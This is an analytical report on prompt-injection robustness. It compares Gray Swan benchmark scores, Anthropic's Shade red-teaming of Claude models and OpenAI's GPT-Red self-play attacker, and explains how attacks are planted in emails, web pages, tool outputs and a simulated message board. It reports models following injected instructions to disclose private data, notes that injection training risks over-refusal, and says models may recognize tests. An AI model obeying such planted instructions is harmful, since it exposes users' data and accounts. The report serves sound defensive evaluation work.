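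Anthropic argues that fallback does not weaken resistance on this benchmark. When Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1, one attack succeeded in 1,653 runs, or 0.06%. When Fable 5.1 answered directly, four succeeded in 5,471 runs, or 0.07%. For Fable 5, the rates were 1.13% with fallback and 1.43% without. These comparisons offer limited reassurance because the two models did not face the same attacks. Fallback happened mostly in coding, where few attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 anyway. A fair test would run both models on the same scenarios. Anthropic did that with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the first edition, and Opus 4.8 was clearly weaker.

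Scores from different editions are therefore not comparable. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with Opus 5's original 2.0% would suggest that the newer model halved the risk, but on the second edition the reduction is almost fivefold. That result is based on only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs, so small differences between models at this level mean very little.

### How far to trust the rankings

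For both editions, Gray Swan picked attacks that worked on several of the models in its competitions. This makes sense for a shared benchmark, because an attack that works on only one model isn't useful for testing the others. But it also excludes attacks that exploit a quirk of one company's model, which are the ones a criminal targeting that company's customers would use. A model could score well by resisting the common attacks and still have serious weaknesses of its own.

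Models that were targets in the competitions are at a disadvantage, because participants adjusted their attacks until they worked on those models. This effect can be large. In the reruns from the published competition, Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks, or about 67. The 44 attacks that had originally broken it made up less than 2% of the set, but at least half of them worked again, accounting for about a third or more of its failures.

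Anthropic warned that the first edition's scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not directly comparable with the rest because both models had been competition targets. Any improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 on that edition would look larger than it was. For the second edition, Anthropic stopped reporting scores for models that had been targets in the recent competitions.

Leaving those models out does not make the comparison completely fair, because the attacks on them may still affect how their successors score. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so an attack refined against one Claude model may work unusually well on the next. But a developer can also benefit from having had a model attacked. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, says that AI companies received the published competition's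 attacks on their own models and on open-weight models so that they could train defenses. If the same happened after later competitions, a company whose older model had been a target could prepare its next one for similar attacks. The published scores do not show which effect is larger.

Safeguards also differ between companies. Anthropic turned off its detectors for injected instructions but left its other classifiers on for the second edition, and competitors' public services may have had their own filters. OpenAI's 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra comes from a version with safeguards enabled. Google's 0.7% for Gemini 4 Argon would put that model slightly ahead of Fable 5.1, but safeguards may also have contributed to that result. If two models score equally well, one with filters and one without, the one without is probably more robust, but a ranking by score would not show this.

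Rankings can reverse from one test to another. On the first edition, GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna did worst. The order was the opposite in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, which use different attacks. TechRepublic reports average attack success rates of 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. These differences are small, but a buyer who relied on them would choose Luna instead of Sol.

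The larger gap between Claude and its competitors has better support, because it also appeared when people could adapt their attacks to each model. Before the release of Sonnet 5, Gray Swan and Anthropic held a one-week contest in which experts attacked a group of models in 11 new scenarios without knowing which model was which. The share of attacks that succeeded was 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Claude models ran without their product safeguards, so these results, if anything, understate their lead.

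These results don't cover the newer models that have since come out. The attacks in the second edition date from April 2026 at the latest, according to OpenAI. Gray Swan plans to update its benchmark every quarter with new competitions, scenarios and models.

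## Anthropic's tests of Claude in coding, computer use and browsing

Gray Swan's benchmarks let buyers compare companies. Anthropic also runs its own tests of Claude in three settings, or surfaces: coding, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. Anthropic says these tests don't allow direct comparisons between providers but do let it track progress across Claude versions. Comparing versions still requires care, because Anthropic introduced stronger attacks and new scenarios during 2026 as its models approached perfect scores.

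### Shade and the three tests

Anthropic tests Claude in coding and computer use with Shade, an automated red-teaming tool made by Gray Swan. Anthropic says Shade combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and insights from human attackers. Shade makes 200 attempts in each scenario, and a scenario counts as broken if at least one works.

The coding test has 40 scenarios. Shade's attacks fit these tasks closely because, before it attacks a new model, it is optimized on the same scenarios against an earlier set of models. The computer-use test has 14 scenarios, in which the model works with the windows and buttons on a screen. The attacker was optimized on these scenarios too.

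The browser test uses attacks by professional red-teamers instead of Shade. In each of its 129 scenarios, the model encounters an attack in a web environment, either in a screenshot or when it reads the page. The attacker gets only ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic keeps these environments out of training and selects ones in which the model always sees the attack. A program checks whether the harmful action took place.

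As in Google's tests of Gemini, these conditions give the attacker advantages that real attackers usually lack.

### Results without safeguards

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios broken. These runs had no added safeguards. Adding them lowers most of the rates and brings the browser rates to zero or close to it. "Thinking" is a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The models appear in order of release. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was released only to selected partners.

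| Model | Thinking | Coding (40 scenarios) | Computer use (14 scenarios) | Browser (129 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | On | 12.71%, 36 | 12.0%, 6 | 50.7%, 98 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 45.26%, 40 | 14.4%, 9 | 47.3%, 99 |
| Mythos Preview | On | 0.0%, 0 | 0.43%, 3 | 5.9%, 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03%, 23 | 7.14%, 7 | 31.5%, 81 |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44%, 38 | 6.21%, 9 | 17.8%, 60 |
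| Mythos 5 | On | 0.45%, 8 | 0.82%, 4 | 29.7%, 71 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31%, 7 | 2.25%, 4 | 0.93%, 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.29%, 6 | 6.04%, 7 | 1.01%, 7 |
| Opus 5 | On | 0.56%, 13 | 0.54%, 1 | 3.70%, 11 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 0.41%, 8 | 0.39%, 1 | 4.30%, 15 |

Opus 4.8's browser rate of 31.5% means that about 406 of 1,290 attempts worked. Those successes fell in 81 of the 129 scenarios, so an attacker with ten tries per scenario got through in 63% of all scenarios. Attacks worked about half the time in those 81 scenarios and never in the other 48. If every attempt had carried the same independent 31.5% chance, ten tries would have succeeded in about 126 scenarios.

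Counting successful attempts rather than broken scenarios can also change how large a difference looks. In the browser with thinking on, four times as many attempts succeeded against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5 (about 48 against 12), but the number of broken scenarios was nearly the same, 11 against 9. Sonnet 5's failures were mostly isolated. In Opus 5's broken scenarios, about four in ten attempts succeeded, so an attacker who found one of those scenarios could expect to succeed repeatedly.

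The browser results also look better than they would under the rules of the other two tests, because the red-teamers had only ten attempts per scenario. With 200 attempts, they would probably succeed in some of the 118 browser scenarios in which Opus 5 resisted every attack.

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 on every surface, whether thinking was on or off. Both models were tested on the same scenarios, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Differences among the best models are much less certain. In computer use, for example, attacks succeeded about 23 times against Mythos 5 (0.82%) and about 15 times against Opus 5 (0.54%), in 2,800 attempts each, and all the successes against Opus 5 came from a single scenario.

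### When thinking helps and when it hurts

Thinking cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding. In the browser, it raised the rate from 17.8% to 31.5% and the number of broken scenarios from 60 to 81.

In coding, thinking also helped three older models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, but all three did slightly worse with it in the browser. In computer use, its effect showed no clear pattern. Thinking more than doubled the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.5, from 19.0% to 41.8%, but cut the rate against Sonnet 5 by more than half.

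When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark in February 2026, thinking raised the attack success rate within 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%. Anthropic did not see this increase in its other tests of Opus 4.6, and thinking had made earlier Claude models more resistant on the Gray Swan benchmark. Nobody has established the cause, and Anthropic could not read the failed runs because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's responses private.

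Reasoning could plausibly make a model either more or less resistant to prompt injection. It may help the model detect that an instruction came from a file, not the user. But it may also lead the model to connect a well-disguised instruction to the user's request and treat it as part of the task. The net effect would then depend on how the attacker disguised the instruction, and the red-teamers who wrote the browser attacks may have used different disguises from Shade's.

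An attack developed against a model with thinking on may also fit that setting better and work less well with thinking off. A fair comparison would use attacks developed separately for each setting. Until someone does that, a company choosing a Claude model should look at the result for the setting and surface its agent will use. The setting matters less for the newest models, since thinking makes little difference to Opus 5 on any surface or to Sonnet 5 in coding and browsing.

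### The same models on harder tests

In Anthropic's February 2026 coding tests, the Shade attacker made 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 4.6 and never succeeded, whether or not the model used thinking. In the computer-use test, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with thinking on was already 0%, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan on a stronger version of the attacker.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 against both the old and new versions of the attacker. With thinking off, the old attacker succeeded on 0.29% of single attempts and the new one on 20.0%. With thinking on, the rate rose from 0% to 17.8%, and the new attacker succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios within 200 attempts. The model was the same in both runs, so the whole increase came from the attacker.

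The browser test changed in a similar way. In February, an automated attacker wrote ten attacks against Opus 4.6 for each of 389 scenarios and succeeded in 2% of the scenarios. For the Mythos Preview system card in April, Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack Opus 4.6 in more complex environments, and 46% of their attempts succeeded. By June, Anthropic had refreshed the browser test again and also had a harder coding test.

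Several models have results on both an earlier and a later test. The table shows the share of scenarios that attacks broke, with 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use and ten in the browser.

| Model and surface | Thinking | Earlier test | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | On | 0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Off | 7.1% | 85.7% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | On | 2.1% | 80.4% |
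| Sonnet 4.6, coding | On | 0% | 90.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, coding | Off | 7.5% | 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6, browser | On | 55.4% | 76.0% |
| Mythos Preview, coding | On | 0% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview, browser | On | 0.7% | 14.7% |

Opus 4.6's coding score of 0% in February and Opus 5's 0.56% in July come from different tests, so they don't show that Claude became slightly easier to attack. Sonnet 4.6 also scored 0% on the old coding test with thinking on, then failed in 36 of 40 scenarios on the new one. Opus 4.6's zero shows that it resisted the old attacker, but it is little evidence of how the model would do against the new one.

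The computer-use test gives the longest consistent record, because Anthropic appears to have kept the stronger attacker since February. Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview have identical computer-use scores in the April and June system cards, and Anthropic confirms that it used the same attacker for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. With thinking on, the attacker's success rate per attempt was 28.0% for Opus 4.5, 17.8% for Opus 4.6, 7.14% for Opus 4.8 and 0.54% for Opus 5. The attacker broke 11 of the 14 scenarios for each of the two older models, seven for Opus 4.8 and one for Opus 5. Resistance to this attacker improved with each of these Opus versions, but not steadily across all Claude models, because Mythos Preview had already scored 0.43% before Opus 4.8 came out.

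### Why later models did worse in the browser

In the April browser test, attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview in only one of 148 environments. Two months later, Anthropic reported that attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 scenarios and against Mythos 5 in 71. The Mythos 5 result mattered beyond its few approved users because Fable 5, released to the public at the same time, runs on the same underlying model.

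Harder attacks and new scenarios explain only part of the change. When Anthropic reran Mythos Preview on the new test, the number of scenarios it failed rose to 19, so the new test was harder. But Mythos 5 failed 52 more scenarios than Mythos Preview on that test.

The new coding test gave a similar result. Attacks succeeded in none of the 40 scenarios against Mythos Preview and in eight against Mythos 5. If the two models were equally resistant, there would be only about a 1 in 128 chance that all eight scenarios where they differed would favor the same model. Anthropic called this a regression and said it was investigating, though it did not expect the difference to matter much against real attackers. In the computer use test, attacks succeeded in three scenarios against one model and four against the other, and Anthropic cautioned against reading much into small differences on so few test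 cases.

A real loss of resistance therefore most likely explains at least part of the browser result. The size of the loss is harder to judge because Anthropic does not name, in its description of the 129-scenario test, the models that the red-teamers used to develop their attacks. If they used Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, they would have kept the attacks that worked on those models, and the scores would exaggerate how much weaker the two are. The attacks also work on at least one other model, Sonnet 4.6, which did even worse, with 98 scenarios broken.

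Mythos 5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, however, where attacks succeeded within 100 attempts 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5 and 6.1% against Mythos Preview. That benchmark contains older attacks and covers only tool use, so this result is compatible with the earlier one. Anthropic described Fable 5 as its most robust generally available model, and it did better than Opus 4.8 on all three surfaces. But their attack success rates in the browser were close, at 29.7% for Fable 5 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, so a customer who wanted a browsing agent would have learned little from Anthropic's description.

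Three weeks after Mythos 5, Anthropic released Sonnet 5, a cheaper and less capable model. Attacks succeeded against it in nine browser scenarios, compared with 71 for Mythos 5. This is consistent with Google's finding with Gemini that a more capable model isn't necessarily more secure. The two Claude models were about equal in coding. In computer use, a somewhat larger share of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, although both models failed in four scenarios. Anthropic has not explained what it did differently in training Sonnet 5.

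The test setup may also have changed between June and July. In July, Anthropic specified that it ran the browser test inside Claude Cowork, while the June cards described the test only as a measure of products that use a browser. The July card repeats the June figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 exactly, which suggests that Anthropic did not retest those models. If the setup did change, some of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could come from the software around the model. A change in setup can't explain Sonnet 5's lead over Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already reported that lead in June.

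### Attackers that learned on older models

An attacker that learned on older models can make a new model seem more resistant to attacks than it is. Some of its attacks exploit behavior specific to one older model, and these may fail on the new model only because it behaves differently. The new model may also have its own weaknesses that the attacker has not learned to look for.

The effect also makes the older models look worse, as it does for the competition targets in Gray Swan's benchmarks. Anthropic notes that Shade trained against Sonnet 4.6, among other models, for the new coding test, so Sonnet 4.6's scores of 36 and 40 broken scenarios are not directly comparable with the others. The drop from 12.71% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.31% for Sonnet 5 therefore reflects both better resistance and an attacker less well matched to Sonnet 5.

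When Anthropic reported in April that attacks had broken Mythos Preview in one of 148 browser environments, it warned that red-teamers had found these attacks against Opus 4.6 and that they might miss weaknesses specific to the new model. On the refreshed test, the share of scenarios broken rose about twentyfold for Mythos Preview but by less than half for Sonnet 4.6. If the refreshed attacks were simply stronger against every model, the two increases would probably be closer, so the earlier test may have missed weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview. However, its April figure rests on a single success, so the exact ratio means little.

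Live attackers provide a partial check because they can adapt to the model they are attacking. The one-week contest that Gray Swan and Anthropic held before Sonnet 5's release produced separate results for coding and computer use. The table compares those results with Shade's for the same two models, all with thinking on.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Shade | 7.03% | 0.31% |
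| Coding, contest | 0.41% | 0.1% |
| Computer use, Shade | 7.14% | 2.25% |
| Computer use, contest | 0.07% | 0.07% |

Shade's coding attacks succeeded about 23 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. Contest participants' coding attacks succeeded about four times as often against Opus 4.8, and their computer-use attacks succeeded equally often against both models. Shade's attacks may have suited Opus 4.8 better than Sonnet 5. The contest rules could also have narrowed the gap, because each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, while Shade can succeed repeatedly in a scenario where a model is vulnerable. The contest had only four coding scenarios and three computer-use scenarios, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

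The contest provides no check on the browser results, because it had no browser scenarios and did not include Mythos 5, which Anthropic had taken out of service in response to a US export-control directive. Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card, so the July figures also lacked this check.

The direct remedy is to optimize the attacker against the new model, as Google did with Gemini. This takes more resources, and because each model faces a different attacker, successive versions are harder to compare. A developer could report results from both a fixed attacker, to measure change between versions, and one optimized on the new model, to look for weaknesses the old attacks miss.

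### Shade against another company's model

The same bias matters when a company other than Anthropic uses Shade. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, the AI company Reflection's first open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Reflection first tested Beam with its own fixed attacks, then commissioned Gray Swan to attack it with Shade.

The fixed tests used a single message, planted in material such as an email, that posed as the user and asked the agent to do something else first. This attack succeeded in 3.1% of 949 runs on one set of tasks and 3.6% of 560 runs on another. Several other open-weight models did better, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on which it never succeeded, but two had rates above 30% on both sets. Reflection also measured how often each model finished the user's task. Nemotron 3 Ultra had low injection rates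 of 1.2% and 4.6%, but it completed only 22% of the tasks in the second set even without an attack, so part of its apparent resistance came from its failure to complete tasks in general.

For the Shade test, Gray Swan collected 85 records of real agents writing code or acting as personal assistants. It chose a point in each record where an outsider could plausibly have planted text of any length, and set a harmful goal that the agent could carry out in a single turn. It then replayed each record to Beam up to that point, inserted an injection written by Shade, and checked whether Beam carried out the goal. Shade had up to 200 attempts per scenario.

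Individual attempts rarely succeeded, partly because Shade by design tries many approaches that fail, but it found at least one working attack in most scenarios. Beam would have looked much safer if it had been tested only with the fixed message, and not against an attacker that could search for attacks.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives two caveats for any comparison between models. The first is that, in the replays, a model may behave unexpectedly when it takes over partway through a task that a different model began. An injection could then fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's resistance.

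The second caveat is that Shade's injection attacker was trained against Claude models. In a comparison, this probably makes Claude look worse and Beam look better than if the attacker had trained equally on both. The effect may be small, because attacks that beat the most resistant Claude model in Gray Swan's public competition often worked on other companies' models too. Still, an attacker trained on Beam could well break more scenarios, so the number Shade broke is better read as a minimum for Beam.

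## OpenAI's automated attacker and the training of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic tests Claude with Shade, which learned by attacking earlier models, while OpenAI trains a language model called GPT-Red to attack OpenAI's own models. OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026, after using its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and scaled up the approach for GPT-6 Astra. It also tests both with GPT-Red, so the results may not show whether the models can resist other attackers.

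### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, as others had done with earlier attackers. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied the method to indirect injection. It noted that no single automatic grader can judge whether an attack worked, because an attacker might want anything from stolen data to a reply in the wrong language. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser.

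OpenAI built a large set of scenarios for GPT-Red. Each one defines what counts as success and what the attacker controls, such as part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. In the inbox case, GPT-Red would write only the fifth email and would succeed if the agent forwarded the user's mail.

GPT-Red writes an injection, sees how the defending model responds, and revises. The defenders are a varied group of language models that train at the same time. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red when it causes a valid failure, and rewards the defender for resisting the attack and completing its original task. In simplified form, let $F=1$ if the attack succeeds and $F=0$ if it fails, and let $T=1$ if the defender completes the user's task and $T=0$ if it doesn't. The rewards are then

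$$R_{\text{attacker}}=F\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{defender}}=(1-F)\,T.$$

Without the $T$, a defender could earn the full reward by never opening an email. With it, that defender earns nothing.

Training both sides at once is called self-play. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, that kind stops earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find another. An attacker learns little from a model that resists everything, a problem Google's researchers faced. Self-play probably eases this problem. GPT-Red's opponents improve alongside it, so it can succeed against them early on and face harder targets later.

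OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant.

### From GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6

The defenders in self-play are separate from the models that customers use. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections, which it then used in training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because a model built to write working attacks would be valuable to criminals.

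Weaker precursors of GPT-Red had already helped train every production model since GPT-5.3, so comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 cannot measure the effect of adversarial training compared with none. Any difference reflects the stronger attacker combined with everything else that changed between the two models.

An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct injections, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks. Judging by the name, they imitate a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

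That is a large drop, but "less than 10%" could still be far above the 0.05% average for all of GPT-Red's direct injections against Sol. If this class of attack still worked 5% of the time, it could make up at most 1% of the attempts behind that average. An attacker who knew about the class would use it every time, so the average would be a poor measure of the risk to that attacker's victims.

OpenAI also tested the model's general capabilities and ran tasks designed to reveal over-refusal, to see whether the training had made it less useful. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. The announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how small a loss these checks would have detected.

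Training against injections can make a model ignore legitimate instructions, a problem that ordinary over-refusal tests could miss. People often want an agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote, such as the setup steps in a code repository or a list of errands in an email from a spouse. A model that had learned to ignore every instruction in a tool result would fail at these tasks. Rewarding the defender for completing its task discourages this, but only if the training scenarios include tasks of this kind.

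### GPT-Red against human attackers

To test GPT-Red on scenarios and goals that were not used in its training, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from the indirect-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. GPT-Red and human red-teamers separately attacked GPT-5.1 in these scenarios. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, and the humans did so in 13%.

The announcement does not give the number of attempts made by GPT-Red or by the human testers. Software can make far more attempts than a person can, so some of the gap in their results may come from the number of attempts rather than their quality. This distinction hardly matters to a defender, because criminals can automate their attacks too. It matters more for the claim that GPT-Red can replace human testers, since people may find attacks that GPT-Red would never try, even if they make fewer attempts.

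GPT-5.1 was also an easy target by mid-2026 standards, since it was built before OpenAI used these attackers in training. But OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5, and also succeeded against a real vending-machine agent in the company's office.

A second experiment separated the effect of GPT-Red's training from that of its general ability. OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini in ten new scenarios. GPT-5.5 was only prompted to act as an attacker. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens. The result suggests that someone using an ordinary model without similar training would be a weaker attacker than GPT-Red.

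### The tests that OpenAI retired

Before GPT-Red, OpenAI measured injection resistance with two sets of known attacks. One set targets connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services, by placing the malicious instruction in the tool's output. The other has a similar format but uses stronger attacks on web search and on function calling, which is how a model uses tools. The table gives the scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as percentages, where higher is better.

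| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

The connectors test had stopped being informative by GPT-5.4, whose score could rise by only 0.2 more points. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped both tests from the GPT-6 Astra system card because recent models had saturated them.

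That description fits the second test less well, at least for the GPT-5.6 models. Sol fell nine points short of a perfect score on it in July. OpenAI may have seen higher scores from Astra, but it did not publish them. By dropping the test, OpenAI also ended the only published series of scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had not written.

OpenAI was still using the older tests a month before it retired them. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August 6, covers new versions of Sol and Luna for everyday use in ChatGPT, and its injection section reports only the two older tests. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings that these versions use and found the versions on par with its previous fast models. The July versions stayed in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in ChatGPT Work, so from August "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean either of two models. OpenAI's GPT-Red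 results for Sol describe the July model, because they were published three days before the new version came out.

### What the internal percentages count

OpenAI added the GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 system card on August 3. In each scenario, GPT-Red controls a single message as its final attack. OpenAI reports the number of successful attacks divided by total queries to the defending model.

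By this measure, Sol failed on 0.05% of queries with direct injections and 3.77% of those with indirect ones. GPT-6 Astra failed on 0.21% of the indirect queries. OpenAI reports that Astra's resistance to direct injections is 99.99% and considers that test saturated too.

A failure rate averaged over queries is hard to interpret when the attacker is still searching for a working injection. If an attacker succeeded on its 27th query in every scenario and then stopped, it would break 100% of the scenarios, but the defender's reported failure rate would be only 3.7% (1 in 27).

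To show how strong GPT-Red is, OpenAI reported that it broke 84% of scenarios on GPT-5.1. The 3.77% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of queries, so the two figures don't show that the risk fell by a factor of 22 between the models. Scenario-level figures for Sol and Astra would make the comparison possible.

Sol's 91.0% score on the fixed search and function-calling attacks suggests that it failed about 9% of the time, yet it failed only 3.77% of the time against GPT-Red's indirect attacks. This is odd because an adaptive attacker should do better than a fixed list. The unit may also explain this result, since GPT-Red's average includes its failed experiments, while OpenAI chose the fixed list from attacks already known to be strong. The two tests also use different scenarios.

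The GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite orders on Gray Swan's benchmark and GPT-Red's indirect test. They rank differently again on search and function-calling, where Terra did best.

### The same models against outside attacks

Gray Swan's benchmark provides a check on OpenAI's internal results because OpenAI did not write the attacks in it. The table shows both sets of results, and lower numbers are better throughout.

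| Test | Unit | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct | Per query | – | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect | Per query | – | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, first edition | Within 15 attempts | 20.8% | 20.0% | – |
| Gray Swan, second edition | Within 15 attempts | – | 27.0% | 8.5% |

A single attempt from the first edition succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, close to the 3.77% in OpenAI's own indirect test. These two numbers don't suggest that OpenAI's test was unusually easy. Sol appears to do about five times worse on the first edition mostly because the results being compared use different units.

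The results for the change from GPT-5.5 to Sol are harder to reconcile. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with every release, and that Sol fails one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the best production model from four months earlier. But on the first edition of Gray Swan's benchmark, the score went from 20.8% to 20.0%, a difference equivalent to less than a quarter of one of its 28 scenarios.

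Part of the explanation may be that the sixfold improvement applies to direct injections, while Gray Swan's benchmark contains only indirect ones. A user who argues with the system prompt uses different methods from a stranger who plants text in a file, so training against one may not help much against the other. But GPT-Red's training included emails, web pages and files, so OpenAI was also trying to improve Sol's resistance to indirect attacks.

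The more worrying possibility is that Sol learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. Training on one attacker's output covers only the methods that attacker discovers. If GPT-Red rarely uses some approach that people find natural, the model gets little training against it, and a test that uses GPT-Red will not reveal the gap. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as especially strong at attacks that use human-like strategies, which should reduce the problem, but the flat score suggests that some of it remains.

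OpenAI measured GPT-Red's success against Sol in environments held out of training. This checks whether Sol's resistance carries over to a new inbox or web page, but the attacker is the same one used in training. Gray Swan's benchmark also changes the attacker, and its attacks were selected because they worked on several models. Such attacks may exploit weaknesses that are harder to train away.

### How much of Astra's improvement carried over

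GPT-6 Astra's outside score improved. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on the second edition is equivalent to going from ten of the 37 scenarios always breaking to about three. The internal failure rate fell much further, by a factor of 18 compared with about three.

The units account for some of this difference. Sol's first-edition results roughly fit a simple split in which attacks never work in 78% of the scenarios and each attempt has a 14% chance in the other 22%. If training made every one of those attempts 18 times less likely to succeed, the rate within 15 attempts would be

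$$0.22\times\left[1-\left(1-\frac{0.14}{18}\right)^{15}\right]\approx 2.4\%.$$

That would be a fall from 20.0% to 2.4%, or about eightfold. An 18-fold improvement per attempt can therefore shrink to an eightfold improvement over 15 attempts, because the attacker has many chances to find a remaining weakness, but it would not normally shrink to threefold. The calculation is only a rough guide, since it uses the first edition and Astra's score comes from the second. Still, it suggests that Astra improved less against other people's attacks than against GPT-Red's.

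The outside result may even flatter the model, because the version of Astra in that test had safeguards enabled.

The improvement can't all be credited to GPT-Red either, because OpenAI also taught Astra to reason through concrete problems, including how to identify and resist injections, and changed the mix of data in the model's initial training. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version of Astra trained without the GPT-Red attacks, which would show how much they contributed.

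OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra use a better design. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data. A separate test used adaptive attackers quite different from the ones in training, and Astra improved on earlier models there too. The card describes no such split for prompt injection. If OpenAI reported injection results separately for GPT-Red and for an attacker that Astra had never trained against, readers could see how much of the 99.79% depends on Astra's familiarity with GPT-Red's attacks.

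### Instructions on a message board

The alignment section of Astra's system card, rather than the prompt injection section, describes another test of planted instructions. OpenAI developed the test while studying how agents with separate tasks find and influence one another.

An agent receives a browsing task but can't connect to the internet. It can reach a simulated message board stored in the browser's local cache. OpenAI has posted instructions there that encourage the agent to disclose private information, promise future favors or approve illicit access. The user has not asked the agent to read the board or talk to anyone on it.

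Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, as OpenAI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

The instructions on the board amount to an indirect injection. Sol's rate of 52% is about 14 times its average in the GPT-Red test. A stuck agent may be more willing to act on advice it finds while looking for another way to finish. It could also matter that the instructions look like a message from a fellow agent rather than a command from a stranger. The test does not separate these explanations, but it shows that a model with a low average can still fail more than half the time in an unusual setting.

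OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behavior and revised it repeatedly, so 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would do this in ordinary use. If the company revised it while watching Sol, the comparison also favors Astra, just as Gray Swan's benchmark favors models that were not competition targets. A result of zero in one setting is weak evidence about others. OpenAI notes that its alignment tests have limits because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested.

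### GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2

Astra's resistance did not extend to the whole GPT-6 family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same test for all three models, GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate on indirect injections was only about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's and almost 14 times Astra's. A company that chose GPT-6 Sol because of Astra's score would then get a model much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol in its resistance to indirect injection.

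OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient model for everyday work. The top of the GPT-6 Astra card listed better resistance to prompt injection as one of the main safety claims. The seven highlights of the GPT-6.2 card that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* do not include it.

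Those highlights do include a decline in jailbreak resistance, and OpenAI then adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests. The decline shows that robustness can fall from one version to the next, so GPT-6 Astra's figures of 0.21% and 8.5% can't be assumed to hold for its successors. It doesn't show that GPT-6.2 is easier to hijack through an email, because a model can get worse at resisting jailbreaks without getting worse at resisting indirect injections.

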